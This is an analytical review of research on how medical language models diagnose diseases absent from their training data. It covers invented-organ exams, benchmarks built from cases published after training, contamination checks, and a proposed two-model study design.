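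Recent models rarely choose "I don't know." Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, tested two of them on the full set in September 2026. GPT-6 Sol, a general model from OpenAI, answered 82.7% of all questions correctly. "I don't know" was the correct answer to 162 questions, including some malformed ones, but the model chose it for only 8.6% of them. Those 162 questions account for 148 of its 237 errors. It answered about 93% of the remaining questions correctly.

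The other model, Jev, gives each option a probability instead of writing text. It rejected all the invented answers on 48 of the 100 Glianorex questions, choosing "None of the above" 38 times and "I don't know" ten times. On the other 52, it chose one of the four medical options. The answer key counts "None of the above" as an error, which is harsh, since it is a sensible reply to a question about an organ that doesn't exist.

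These results don't update the 64% average, because choosing the textbook's answer now counts as a mistake. They show that a model in late 2026 can do very well on real exam questions and still pick an answer when it should decline. Declining is a separate skill from knowing how reliable one's answers are. Jev's probabilities matched its accuracy on MetaMedQA much better than GPT-6 Sol's matched its own, yet Jev chose "I don't know" almost as rarely. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a reanalysis with GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1-nano, likewise treats confidence and the recognition of unanswerable questions as separable abilities.

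A model may pick an answer even if it can recognise that the organ is fictional. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT recognised the Glianorex as fictional when an exam question about it was followed by the question in the paper's title. Exam questions invite a best guess, so a prompt that penalised wrong answers might produce more refusals.

### Invented physiology and a public answer key

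A real disease that is new to a model still obeys ordinary biology. If a doctor reads that an unfamiliar illness destroys the adrenal glands, which make several vital hormones, they can predict low blood pressure and salt loss. Doctors can make few such predictions about the Glianorex, because the behavior of its arteries and hormones was invented for the textbook. The two physicians complained that many questions relied on fictional terms and simple recall, so they had to guess. Their 27% score is therefore weak evidence of how doctors reason about unfamiliar diseases, and the comparison doesn't show that models reason better than doctors.

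The invented diseases also borrow from real ones, and the advice to the night-shift worker would suit many real patients. Some of the 64% therefore comes from general medical sense, a legitimate ability that would help with a real unseen disease. Griot and colleagues can't say how much, and the options-only test doesn't separate it from exam technique. All the questions also concern one organ from one physician's overview, and a second invented organ might be easier or harder to guess about.

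The questions and textbooks may also be in the training data of later models, because the team has published both. The 14 models in the main test avoid this problem because they all came out before the first version of the paper. DeepSeek-V3-0324 came out nine months after that version, so there is some doubt about the options-only score. GPT-6 Sol may also have seen the material, since its training data run to April 2026. In MetaMedQA, such exposure could even lower a score, because a model that had learned the textbook would choose the textbook's answer over "I don't know".

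An easy remedy is to invent something else. *Could you be wrong* did this on a small scale with a new disease, Clapzym Morphistic Disorder. ChatGPT recognised that as fictional too, so it didn't need exposure to the Glianorex papers to spot an invention. For real medicine, *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) presents MedEvalArena, a benchmark that researchers can regenerate instead of reusing the same public questions. Griot and colleagues recommend checking their findings with questions on clinical knowledge published after a model's training cutoff, which would bring back real physiology but give a weaker guarantee that the model hadn't seen the material in training.

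## Testing on cases and diseases published after training

Researchers can get unseen material without inventing it if they wait for doctors to publish something new. A model can't have trained on an article that appeared after its training cutoff, so researchers can score it on material from before and after that date and take the difference:

fall = accuracy on older material − accuracy on newer material

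If the newer material is no harder than the older, the fall estimates how much earlier exposure had helped the model.

A fall in performance on newer material means different things depending on whether the patients or the diseases are new. If the material describes new patients with long-known diseases, the model has probably read about the diseases but not about these patients, so a fall suggests that it remembered some of the older cases. If doctors first described the disease after the cutoff, the model also lacks medical knowledge of it. Only such a disease is unseen in pretraining, but almost all published tests use new patients with known diseases.

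Comparing dates is one of several ways to detect contamination. Researchers can search a developer's training text for the test cases, but few developers publish that text. Researchers can also give the model the first half of a case and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word, but a model may reproduce a diagnosis from its training text without reproducing the wording. Comparing dates requires only the date of each case and the model's training cutoff.

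### LiveMedBench: questions from online medical forums

Yan and colleagues released LiveMedBench in February 2026 and designed it to grow every week. Its 2,756 cases come from four online medical communities, two in English and two in Chinese, where verified physicians answer questions. The earliest posts date from January 2023. One language model extracts the patient's story, the question and the physician's advice from each discussion. Another model compares the advice with guidelines and medical articles, and the software discards the case if these sources contradict any part of the advice.

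For scoring, a language model turns the physician's advice into about six criteria per case, with weights from −10 to 10. GPT-4.1 then checks which criteria an answer meets. The score is the sum of their weights divided by the highest possible sum, and negative totals count as zero. Suppose the criteria give 8 points for identifying norovirus and 5 for advice on fluids, and take off 6 for suggesting antibiotics. An answer that identifies norovirus and suggests antibiotics, but doesn't mention fluids, scores 2/13, or 15%. The score therefore measures the quality of the medical advice as a whole, not just the diagnosis. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 39.2%.

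Of the 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases from after their cutoff than on the full set. The largest fall, for Kimi K2, was 3.99 points. These figures understate the difference between older and newer cases, because the full set contains both:

reported fall = share of cases from before the cutoff × actual fall

GPT-4o has a listed cutoff of October 2023. If the cases were spread evenly over time, about a quarter of them would predate it, and the reported fall for GPT-4o would be a quarter of the actual fall.

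The fall in so many models' scores is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems. The models all answered questions from the same pool, so if the newer questions were harder, nearly all the models would do worse on them whether or not they had memorised anything. Another experiment by Yan and colleagues suggests that difficulty did vary. They tested six models on cases from January 2026 alone, with and without medical documents to consult.

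| Model | All cases | January 2026 | January 2026, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2% | 36.8% | 37.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.3% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| Baichuan M3 | 25.6% | 24.5% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.0% | 23.2% | 24.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5% | 16.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.5% | 8.7% | 15.5% |

Qwen3-14B has a listed date of May 2025. No model's score fell by more than 3.99 points on its post-cutoff cases, so Qwen3-14B must have scored at least 11.5% on those cases overall, but it scored only 8.7% on the ones from January. Contamination can't explain the lower January score, because the model had seen none of the post-cutoff cases. By the same calculation, GLM-4.5 scored at least 18.5% on its post-cutoff cases overall, compared with 16.2% on the ones from January. The January cases may have been harder, or there may have been too few for a stable score.

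Yan and colleagues attribute the falls to contamination and outdated knowledge. They note that the documents raised all six scores, as they would if the models lacked recent knowledge. But they report no matching test on older cases, where documents might have helped just as much. They also used the same kind of document search to choose the cases, keeping those whose answers agreed with such documents. When they had GPT-4.1 classify the errors in each leading model's 100 worst answers, gaps in knowledge were rare. The most common error, at 35% to 48%, was failing to take account of the patient's circumstances.

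### Published case reports

*MedReaMM* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found no notable fall in accuracy on newer cases. The team tested 23 models on 625 published cases, each with a patient's history and an average of almost three medical images, and asked for ten possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. About 70% of the cases came from medical journals such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the rest from case databases. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, listed the main diagnosis in 68.0% of cases. The team then compared accuracy by year of publication, assuming that no model had trained on cases from 2025, and concluded that contamination had little or no effect.

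This result doesn't necessarily contradict LiveMedBench. Medical advice goes out of date as guidelines change, while the correct diagnosis of a known disease mostly stays the same, so outdated knowledge would lower LiveMedBench scores more. The choice of models may also matter. Ten models were tested on both benchmarks, but LiveMedBench scores fell most for Kimi K2 and the GLM series, and MedReaMM included only one small GLM model and no version of Kimi.

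MedReaMM could also easily have missed a fall in accuracy of a few points. The paper shows the results by year only in a chart and doesn't say how many cases date from 2025. If there were 60, and a model got about 60% of all cases right, the margin of error on the difference would be ±13 points. Splitting the cases by calendar year also puts some on the wrong side of a model's training cutoff. Yan and colleagues list cutoffs of October 2023 for GPT-4o and March 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4. The 2024 cases were therefore also new to GPT-4o, while Claude Sonnet 4 could have trained on some of the 2025 ones. Both errors would make a fall look smaller.

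*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies how a doctor's opinion sways a model, but as a side check it compares cases published before and after each model's training cutoff. The study used 61 *NEJM* cases published between January 2024 and January 2026 and ran each one 20 times. Five models, in 17 settings that differed mostly in how long the model could reason, had cases on both sides of their cutoff. On average, they included the correct diagnosis 0.83 points more often for the newer cases.

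Results differed between developers, which that average does not show. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both Gemini 3 models have the same stated cutoff, January 2025, so all three were tested on the same 31 older and 30 newer cases. The table shows the share of runs that included the correct diagnosis, averaged over each model's settings. For the last two columns, the models also received a doctor's list of possible diagnoses that left out the correct one.

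| Model | Older cases | Newer cases | Older cases, misleading list | Newer cases, misleading list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.1% | 67.8% | 75.4% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.2% | 79.6% | 76.9% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.9% | 82.2% | 78.1% | 79.4% |

The Gemini models did better on the newer cases, so those cases were probably not harder in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6 points lower on them, a change about 12 points worse than that of the Gemini models. The misleading list lowered Claude's score only on the newer cases. This pattern could arise if Claude had memorized the older cases, because a model that has memorized the answer is less likely to follow a doctor who missed it.

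With only 61 cases, the difference could also be chance. Lopez and colleagues write that no model did significantly worse on the newer cases, but their table marks the difference as significant for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two settings without the misleading list. A rough calculation comes close to the table's p-values if it counts each of the 20 runs as a separate case. Counting by case would give a margin of error of roughly ±20 points, so the statement in the text is safer.

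### A cleaner test on drug targets

The most careful use of the method has been in forecasting, not diagnosis. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (Siu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six open models could predict which proteins would become drug targets. For a given disease and year, a model rated proteins that entered their first clinical trial for that disease that year, mixed with ten times as many that didn't. The other proteins were plausible choices because they had already been in trials for related diseases.

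The team measured success by AUROC, which here is the chance that a model rates a protein that entered a trial above one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The questions covered 2021 to 2026, and the team split them at each model's training cutoff, which was December 2023 for the two Llama models and about June 2024 for the others. The table shows the largest model from each of the three families.

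| Model | Before cutoff, no evidence | After cutoff, no evidence | After cutoff, evidence from before the trial | After cutoff, newest database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.749 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 0.769 | 0.768 | 0.773 | 0.942 |
| Gemma 2-27B | 0.766 | 0.749 | 0.743 | 0.851 |

When the six models had no evidence to consult, their AUROC changed by −0.007 after the cutoff. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for several questions about the same disease, was −0.035 to +0.021. Any fall is therefore probably no larger than 0.035, about a seventh of the models' lead over guessing. Siu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly judged which targets were plausible rather than remembering the trials.

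This test also has a control that the medical ones lack. The team ranked the same proteins by a count of their past trials for related diseases. Memorization can't affect this count, so any change in its accuracy must come from the questions. Relative to the count, the models improved by 0.016 after the cutoff (−0.024 to +0.056), which is compatible with no change.

An earlier version of the study shows why the control matters. The models' accuracy was lower on questions from later years, which could have been mistaken for a lack of newer knowledge. But a ranking that used no language model also did worse on those questions. The team had chosen the incorrect answer options in a way that made the earlier questions easier, and it redid the whole test after reviewers commented.

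A model that searches for evidence can find the answer itself, as the last column of the table shows. The models seemed to forecast far better with the newest version of a biomedical database, but for most of the correct targets, the search results included the trial itself. Siu and colleagues avoided this leak by restoring the database to its state before each trial. With that evidence, the models improved little or not at all. The article search in liteOdyssey could leak answers in the same way, whatever the cutoff of its language model.

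We can't assume that diagnosis would show the same small fall. Researchers tend to test the same proteins repeatedly, so a model can do well by learning which ones are popular. A patient's diagnosis is harder to guess that way, and memorization might help more with a famous *NEJM* case than with one line in a trial registry. The models are also small by late-2026 standards, and they answered only yes or no, without written reasoning. The proteins and diseases were usually known before the cutoff, and only the trials linking them were new.

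### Uncertain dates

Comparing results on older and newer cases requires an accurate training cutoff for each model. When a developer doesn't disclose one, Yan and colleagues use the model's release date. This ensures that the newer cases were published after training, but cases published between the true cutoff and the release count as older even though the model never saw them, which shrinks the measured fall in performance. Using the release date can also leave very few newer cases. Two of the LiveMedBench models have a listed date of January 2026, a month before the benchmark appeared.

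Even an exact cutoff doesn't cleanly separate what was in a model's training data from what wasn't. Other articles and websites repeat a case report for years, so the training data usually contains less about a case from the month before the cutoff than about one from five years earlier. A case published after the cutoff may already have been online as a preprint or conference abstract, and companies often announce clinical trials before they start. To check for this, Siu and colleagues left out the first year after each model's cutoff, when trials announced before the cutoff are most likely, and still found no fall (+0.012, with an interval of −0.027 to +0.050).

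*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes a test that removed most of this doubt for a single case. The developers of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO ran it on an *NEJM* case on 26 June 2025, the day the journal published the case. Building a large test set this way would take years, even using every new case, and most of the diseases in it would still be old ones.

### Diseases described after the cutoff

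Tests of language models on newly described diseases are hard to find. The 150 liteOdyssey cases without an Orphanet entry are only a rough substitute. The benchmark in *MedCaseAgent* (2026) includes a test set of case reports from after January 2026. It labels reports of rare diseases and of unusual or unprecedented presentations, but a rare disease may have been described long before a model was trained. Some studies deliberately exclude new diseases. *Assessing the Utility of Large Language Models for Phenotype-Driven Gene Prioritization* (2024) used only diseases with an established genetic cause, and took its written case descriptions from articles published before 2021 so that the descriptions predated the cutoff of GPT-3, the oldest model in the study.

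COVID-19 provided such a test, but mainly for models that match chest images with text. *MedKLIP* (2023) introduced a model trained on X-ray reports from before the pandemic. When the prompt described COVID-19 instead of just naming it, AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.74 and accuracy from 0.59 to 0.70. In *TIER* (2022), three models with no COVID-19 in their training data had to tell it apart from other kinds of pneumonia. The prompts described how the two differ on scans, such as whether the cloudy areas lie near the edge of the lungs or towards the centre. All three scored between 0.75 and 0.76.

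These models could use a description of a new disease because the description consisted of familiar findings. This agrees with the liver-scan results for Diagnosis by Composition. But doctors had to study COVID-19 and write the description first, so the models didn't identify the disease's features on their own.

Language models were much weaker when COVID-19 appeared, and researchers soon trained them on the new literature. Oniani and Wang (2020), in *A Qualitative Evaluation of Language Models on Automatic Question-Answering for COVID-19*, retrained GPT-2 on articles about the disease to answer questions. This is a sensible way to update a model, but the disease was then no longer unseen. Every current model has been trained on a great deal of text about COVID-19, so it can't be used to test them on a new disease.

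A disease first described after a model's training cutoff could test how the model handles diseases absent from its training data. One candidate is ReNU syndrome, a disorder of brain development that geneticists first described in 2024. It was the most common diagnosis among liteOdyssey's UDN patients. Llama 3.1-70B has a documented cutoff of December 2023, and because its weights are public, a hospital could run it on private records. Researchers could give the model published descriptions of ReNU syndrome and several similar, older syndromes, then ask which one fits the patient.

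They would also need patients with the older syndromes and a second model trained on text about ReNU syndrome. If Llama trailed the second model by more on the ReNU patients than on the others, a description in the prompt would not fully make up for the disease's absence from pretraining. With only one new disease, though, the result might depend on how distinctive that disease is, even with many patients.

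Researchers would have to check that each disease was new to the model, because journals can publish cases of a disease before it has a name. Doctors first identified VEXAS syndrome, an inflammatory disease that mainly affects older men, in 2020. By then, journals had published cases with its mix of inflamed cartilage and abnormal bone marrow under older diagnoses. A model with a 2019 cutoff could have learned that these problems occur together without reading the name VEXAS. Searching the older literature for each disease's main combination of findings would catch some of the diseases that weren't new to the model, though probably not all.

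## Why accuracy falls on unseen diseases, and where the tests agree and differ

The tests described so far withheld diseases at different stages of training and used different baselines. The table compares the main tests.

| Test | Stage the diseases or cases were absent from | Unseen material | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfiDx | Fine-tuning | 6 diseases, 409 notes | Same models before fine-tuning | Gain of 6 to 9 points, against at least 13 on seen diseases |
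| RareDxR1 | Training on patient cases | About 50 diseases, 52 cases | DeepSeek-R1 | Top-10 recall of 50%, against 29% |
| liteOdyssey | Development of the written procedure | 679 diseases, up to 1,181 cases | Same model alone | Top-1 recall of 59%, against 26% |
| Diagnosis by Composition | Training on scans | 4 diseases, 482 outside scans | Same model trained with the disease | AUROC of 0.64, against 0.74 |
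| Glianorex | All training | 1 invented organ, 488 questions | Guessing | 64% correct, against 25% |
| LiveMedBench | Pretraining (cases only) | New cases, mostly of known diseases | Same model on all cases | 32 of 38 models lower, by up to 4 points |

A lower score on unseen diseases has at least six possible causes. Fine-tuning may bias the model toward the diseases in the fine-tuning data, or the model may never have learned to connect a patient's findings with the missing disease. Pretraining text may contain little about that disease. The withheld diseases may be harder for anyone to diagnose, the notes may come from a new source, or the grader may reject correct answers that use another name for the disease. Several of these causes can act at once, so identifying any one of them requires evidence that the others wouldn't produce.

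### Answers pulled toward the trained diseases

ConfiDx was trained only on notes whose correct diagnosis was one of 12 diseases. Given a note about any other disease, it may answer with whichever of the 12 the note most resembles.

Shortcut learning makes this more likely. A model learns a shortcut when it relies on a surface feature that happens to predict the answer in its training data. For example, if only one of the trained diseases causes jaundice, the model can identify that disease by jaundice alone and may not learn its other signs. It will then tend to mistake a withheld disease that also causes jaundice for the trained one. Nguyen and colleagues list shortcut learning among the reasons language models perform poorly on unfamiliar cases.

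The main ConfiDx article doesn't count how often the models wrongly named each disease, which would be direct evidence of a bias toward the diseases they were trained on. Its scores show only that at most 71% to 74% of the fine-tuned models' answers could have been trained diseases, because the models correctly named an untrained disease in 26% to 29% of the notes. A strong bias is therefore possible.

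The RareDxR1 results may reflect a bias toward diseases with many training cases. For diseases with 1 to 18 training cases, RareDxR1 led DeepSeek-R1 by 10.8 points when the right disease could be anywhere among ten suggestions, but by only 2.4 points when it had to come first. For diseases with 19 or more training cases, the leads were 22.6 and 18.0 points. So when a disease had few training cases, RareDxR1 often listed it but ranked another disease higher. Such a bias would produce this pattern, but Jiang and colleagues don't report which diseases came first instead.

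Researchers could test for a pull by training two models on different lists of diseases and giving both the same notes about a disease on neither list. For example, the notes could describe autoimmune hepatitis, which can resemble another liver disease, primary biliary cholangitis. If there is a pull, the model trained on primary biliary cholangitis should give that answer much more often than the other model. None of the other five causes would make the wrong answers follow the training list.

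### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The strength of the pull may depend on the training method. ConfiDx uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples with known answers. Reinforcement learning instead rewards correct answers that the model generates.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on a card game and a navigation task. In the game, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model moved through city streets using compass directions during training and "left" and "right" in the test. In both tests, the prompt stated the new rule. Two further tests kept the training rules but changed the colour of the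 cards in the game and the city in the navigation task.

All runs used a Llama model with 11 billion weights. For each test of a new rule, both methods started from the same partly trained version and used equal amounts of computation.

| Task | Change in the test | Start | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | Card values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
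| Cards as images | Card values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | Type of direction | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | Type of direction | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images | Card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation, images | City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score in all six tests, and reinforcement learning raised it in all six. (The scores for new cities are all multiples of 1/18, so that test may have had as few as 18 routes.)

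ConfiDx used only supervised fine-tuning, with ten passes through its training notes, yet it improved on unseen diseases. One reason may be that a new disease doesn't contradict what a model has learned about other diseases, whereas the new card values in Chu and colleagues' game contradict the old ones, so a model that has learned the old rule thoroughly will get the new game wrong. Chu and colleagues' model had also already learned the answer format, while the ConfiDx base models hadn't, so some of the improvement may come from learning the format.

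The advantage of reinforcement learning may not carry over to diagnosis either. In the card game, a program gave feedback on each attempt, and the model could then try again. Reinforcement learning raised the score under the new rule by 6.0 points with up to ten checks, but by only 0.5 points with one. A model diagnosing a patient has no such program to show that its first answer is wrong.

Reinforcement learning also needed a supervised stage first, because the Llama model's answers were otherwise too disorganised for it to work. But after too much supervised training, reinforcement learning couldn't restore performance on the new rule. In the examples Chu and colleagues give, the model "collapses to the training rule". Those examples are the closest published parallel to a model that keeps naming the diseases it was trained on.

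RareDxR1 combined supervised training with reinforcement learning. In a version with 14 billion weights, supervised training alone raised top-10 recall from 42.2% to 62.2%, reinforcement learning alone raised it to 52.1%, and the two together raised it to 69.3%. But 95% of the test cases involved seen diseases, and the paper doesn't report these scores separately for seen and unseen diseases, so supervised training could have helped most overall while doing little for the unseen ones.

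The choice of training examples may matter as much as the training method. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the examples before supervised fine-tuning to help models handle unfamiliar material. It also cites evidence that small models can learn to reason better from a larger model's worked solutions than through reinforcement learning.

### Labelling cells from four unseen diseases

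Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Cell-o1*, made a similar comparison in biology. Each puzzle lists the most active genes in each of 8 to 15 cells from one donor and describes the donor, including any disease. The model has to match each cell type in a shuffled list to one cell.

The team trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model. One learned only the correct answers. The other, Cell-o1, first learned from 3,912 correct solutions written out by OpenAI's o1 model, then from reinforcement learning that rewarded it only when it labelled every cell in a puzzle correctly. The main test had 1,095 puzzles. Another 539 came from patients with diseases absent from the training data, namely breast cancer, melanoma, lupus and colorectal cancer.

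| Model | Cells correct, main test | Cells correct, unseen diseases | Whole puzzles correct, main test | Whole puzzles correct, unseen diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 13.5% | 23.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, answers only | 61.8% | 64.8% | 24.8% | 11.7% |
| Cell-o1 | 68.5% | 81.8% | 32.9% | 39.0% |
| o1 | 64.8% | 79.8% | 19.0% | 28.2% |

The puzzles about unseen diseases seem to have been easier, because cell accuracy on them was 15 points higher for o1 and 10 points higher for the original Qwen model, neither of which was trained on the puzzles. The answers-only version gained only 3 points, and its share of completely correct puzzles fell by half. Its cell accuracy alone would not show any decline on the new diseases.

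Fang and colleagues suggest that Cell-o1 did better because it reasons step by step. That is plausible, but Cell-o1 was trained with both written reasoning and reinforcement learning, and the study doesn't report how a version trained with only one of them did on unseen diseases. The base model matters too. A Llama model with 8 billion weights, also trained only on answers, solved 29.7% of the puzzles in the main test and 28.3% of those about unseen diseases, a far smaller fall than Qwen's.

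Cell-o1's lead over o1 on unseen diseases comes almost entirely from melanoma. The published percentages imply that Cell-o1 solved 27 more of the 539 puzzles than o1, and melanoma accounts for 26 of those 27. The two models were nearly tied on the other three diseases.

In this test, the answers were cell types, and the disease was only background information. Many of these cell types, such as macrophages, occur in most tissues, so the models had probably trained on most of the correct labels. Using familiar labels in an unfamiliar disease should be easier than naming a disease that was never an answer in training.

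### Missing links between findings and disease

A model may have learned a lot about a disease and still fail to name it from a patient's findings. ConfiDx seems to have had this problem, since it accepted 148 of the clinicians' 162 correct diagnoses, far more than it could have made on its own.

Zhou and colleagues also gave the models 20 published case reports, along with the correct diagnosis and its criteria, and asked whether the evidence was sufficient. ConfiDx was right in 80% to 90% of cases, compared with an average of 52% for five large commercial models. On hospital notes about unseen diseases, where it wasn't given the diagnosis, ConfiDx flagged only 47% of the uncertain notes. The comparison between the two tests is rough, because the case reports may have been easier to read and may have covered diseases in ConfiDx's training data.

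Researchers can test whether a model is missing the link from findings to disease by asking it to list a disease's typical findings and, separately, to name the disease from those findings. If it can do only the first, it has learned the connection in only one direction. They can then add descriptions of several diseases, including the right one, to the prompt. Accuracy should recover if the missing link was the problem. It may not recover if fine-tuning has biased the model toward other answers, just as Chu and colleagues' supervised models failed even though the prompt stated the new card values.

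In the scan results, the effect of withholding a disease from training varied by disease. In the test on outside patients, withholding any of the four diseases removed most of the training labels for two of its defining findings. Yet the change in AUROC ranged from a gain of 0.08 for metastasis to a loss of 0.33 for haemangioma. The loss was larger for diseases the model recognised better after training on them, and all four scores without that training were between 0.58 and 0.68.

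Haemangioma fills with contrast dye from the edge inwards, a distinctive pattern that a model doesn't need to recognise for any other disease in Hou and colleagues' training set. Training on haemangioma may therefore have improved accuracy more than training on the other diseases did. This explanation is tentative because there were only four diseases and one training run for each score, and random error in the scores for seen diseases would produce some of the same pattern in the results.

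### Thin coverage in pretraining

DeepSeek-R1, the baseline for RareDxR1, also did much worse on the diseases with no training cases, perhaps because the text it was trained on contained little about them. But those diseases may be hard to recognise however much a model is trained on them, and the RareDxR1 test can't separate the two explanations.

The liteOdyssey results show what happens when the model can look diseases up. Without tools, GPT-5.4 ranked the right disease first in 35.1% of the LIRICAL cases but only 10.7% of the unmapped cases, whose diseases have no Orphanet link. With the procedure and tools, it reached 58.6% and 60.7%. Looking diseases up removed the whole 24-point difference. If the unmapped diseases had been harder to recognise from their findings, some of that difference should have remained. Thin coverage is therefore the better explanation here, unless the tools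 found the articles describing the test patients more often for the unmapped cases.

A more direct test would use a base model with public pretraining text and count the passages that mention each disease. Among diseases that doctors find equally difficult, accuracy should rise with that count. A model with thin coverage of a disease should also do badly both at listing its findings and at naming the disease from them.

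### Diseases that are hard for any diagnostician

Some diseases have no distinctive sign, or share all their signs with a more common illness. Doctors would do worse on these diseases too, even with reference works. The ConfiDx study can't show whether doctors also find the unseen diseases harder, because its clinicians diagnosed only notes about those diseases.

An easier check would be to run a program such as Exomiser, which compares findings with stored disease profiles. It has no pretraining text or fine-tuning cases, so neither could explain a fall in its accuracy. If it did as badly on the withheld diseases as the language model did, the findings would be the likely cause. Researchers would first have to check that the stored profiles are as complete for the withheld diseases as for the others, because many rare diseases have poor profiles.

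### A new hospital or type of note

ConfiDx's accuracy gain at a second hospital was at least as large as the minimum calculated for the first. RareDxR1's gains carried over less well from published case reports to notes from the Boston hospital in MIMIC-IV. Training raised the top-10 recall of its Qwen3-14B version, the one used in the comparison by number of training cases, by 29.4 points on the case reports (from 46.0% to 75.3%) but by only 15.1 points on the hospital notes (from 50.2% to 65.3%).

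The base model did slightly better on the hospital notes, so they don't seem to have been harder. The change in the type of text is the obvious explanation for the smaller gain, although some of the 239 diseases in those notes may also have had no training cases. The ConfiDx test involved a smaller change, from one hospital's notes to another's.

Separating the effect of a new source from that of a new disease takes four accuracy scores, for seen and unseen diseases at both the old and new sources. If the new source causes the drop, accuracy on seen diseases should also fall there. Of the tests in the opening table, only the one on liver scans has all four scores.

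### Correct answers marked wrong

If grading is the cause, physicians who review the answers marked wrong should overturn more of them for unseen diseases than for seen ones. The physicians would need to review the answers without knowing which group a disease was in or which model gave the answer.

Two physicians scored 240 liteOdyssey and baseline answers for patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network on a six-point scale. They disagreed on 66, mostly by small amounts. They agreed with the automatic judge on 86% to 87% of the answers it had graded with high confidence, and less often on the rest. Grading errors at that rate could hide or create a gap of a few points if they were more common in one group.

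A base model can also describe a patient correctly without giving the diagnosis in the answer key. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the LLaMA base model answered "severe metabolic acidosis" for a patient with acute liver failure. The patient's blood was too acidic, but the answer key listed the underlying disease. Fine-tuning teaches a model to name diseases instead of their effects, which should also help with unseen diseases. Part of the gain over the base model may therefore come from learning what kind of answer to give.

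Choosing from a list avoids most naming problems but makes the task easier. When Fang and colleagues removed the list of cell types, Cell-o1's accuracy on cells fell from 68.5% to 33.7%, while o1's fell from 64.8% to 44.1%. They used a similarity score to decide which answers were close enough to count as correct, so grading may explain some of the drop. Still, Cell-o1 outperformed o1 only with the list.

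### Why some falls are large and others small

How much performance falls on unseen diseases depends heavily on the measure. The table compares the fall in raw accuracy between seen and unseen diseases with the fall in the gain over a baseline. A minus sign means the figure rose.

| Test | Fall in raw accuracy | Fall in gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| RareDxR1, top-10 recall (19 or more training cases against none) | 38.3 points | 1.5 points |
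| liteOdyssey, development against held-out LIRICAL cases | 8.5 points | 0.6 points |
| ConfiDx, BioLLaMA-70B | at least 6.9 points | at least 5.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on answers only, cells correct | −3.0 points | 7.2 points |
| Cell-o1, cells correct | −13.4 points | −3.2 points |

RareDxR1 has by far the largest fall in raw accuracy but almost no fall in its lead. The answers-only Qwen model shows the opposite pattern because its unseen test was easier. Raw accuracy measures what a hospital needs to know, which is how often the model will be right. The change in gain is a closer measure of the effect of leaving a disease out of training, if the baseline is the same model before training. RareDxR1's baseline is a different model, and Jiang and colleagues don't give Qwen3-14B's score for each group, so the true change in gain could be quite different from 1.5 points.

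The tests also differ in what the developers changed. liteOdyssey's developers wrote general instructions and didn't change the model's weights, so no fine-tuning could bias its answers toward the 43 development diseases. Its tools also supplied descriptions of unseen diseases during the test, which largely removes missing links and thin coverage as problems. ConfiDx and RareDxR1 could use only what their weights contained. But training the weights doesn't always reduce the gain on unseen diseases, since Cell-o1's gain was slightly larger for those diseases.

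Diagnosis by Composition has no row in this table because its seen and unseen scores come from the same diseases and patients, so its average fall of 0.10 in AUROC needs no correction for unseen diseases being harder. The Glianorex test has no row because the organ it covers has no seen version for comparison. LiveMedBench has no row because its new cases mostly involve known diseases, which also helps explain why its falls were small.

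### A design that separates the causes

The following design would separate most of these causes for a fine-tuned model. It requires two training runs.

1. State which part of the training data will lack the diseases, and search that part for mentions of them as well as for diagnoses. A claim about fine-tuning doesn't require a disease to be absent from pretraining.

2. Group diseases that are similar in specialty, number of available notes and frequency in published text. Within each group, assign half of the diseases at random to list A and half to list B. Train one model on the diseases in list A and another on those in list B, with equal numbers of notes, and test both models on every disease.

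3. Put close relatives on the same list, so that a model can't learn about a withheld disease from a near-identical one. Types 1 and 3 of Cornelia de Lange syndrome, for example, belong together. Look for each disease under all its names, and remove training notes that mention a withheld disease as a secondary diagnosis or in the patient's history.

4. Run the base model on both lists with the same prompt and grading. This shows whether training on other diseases helped with the unseen ones. Repeat the test with disease descriptions in the prompt to separate missing knowledge from a pull toward trained diseases.

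5. Use many diseases with a moderate number of notes each, such as a hundred diseases per list with 20 notes each.

6. Publish the results for each disease, including which wrong diseases the models named. If model A's errors favour list A and model B's favour list B, fine-tuning has pulled the answers toward the trained diseases.

Each disease is in one model's training data but not the other's, so the difficulty of the disease and its notes cancels out. The invented scores below show the calculation.

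| | Diseases in list A | Diseases in list B |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on list A | 50% | 38% |
| Model trained on list B | 36% | 46% |
| Seen minus unseen | 14 points | 8 points |

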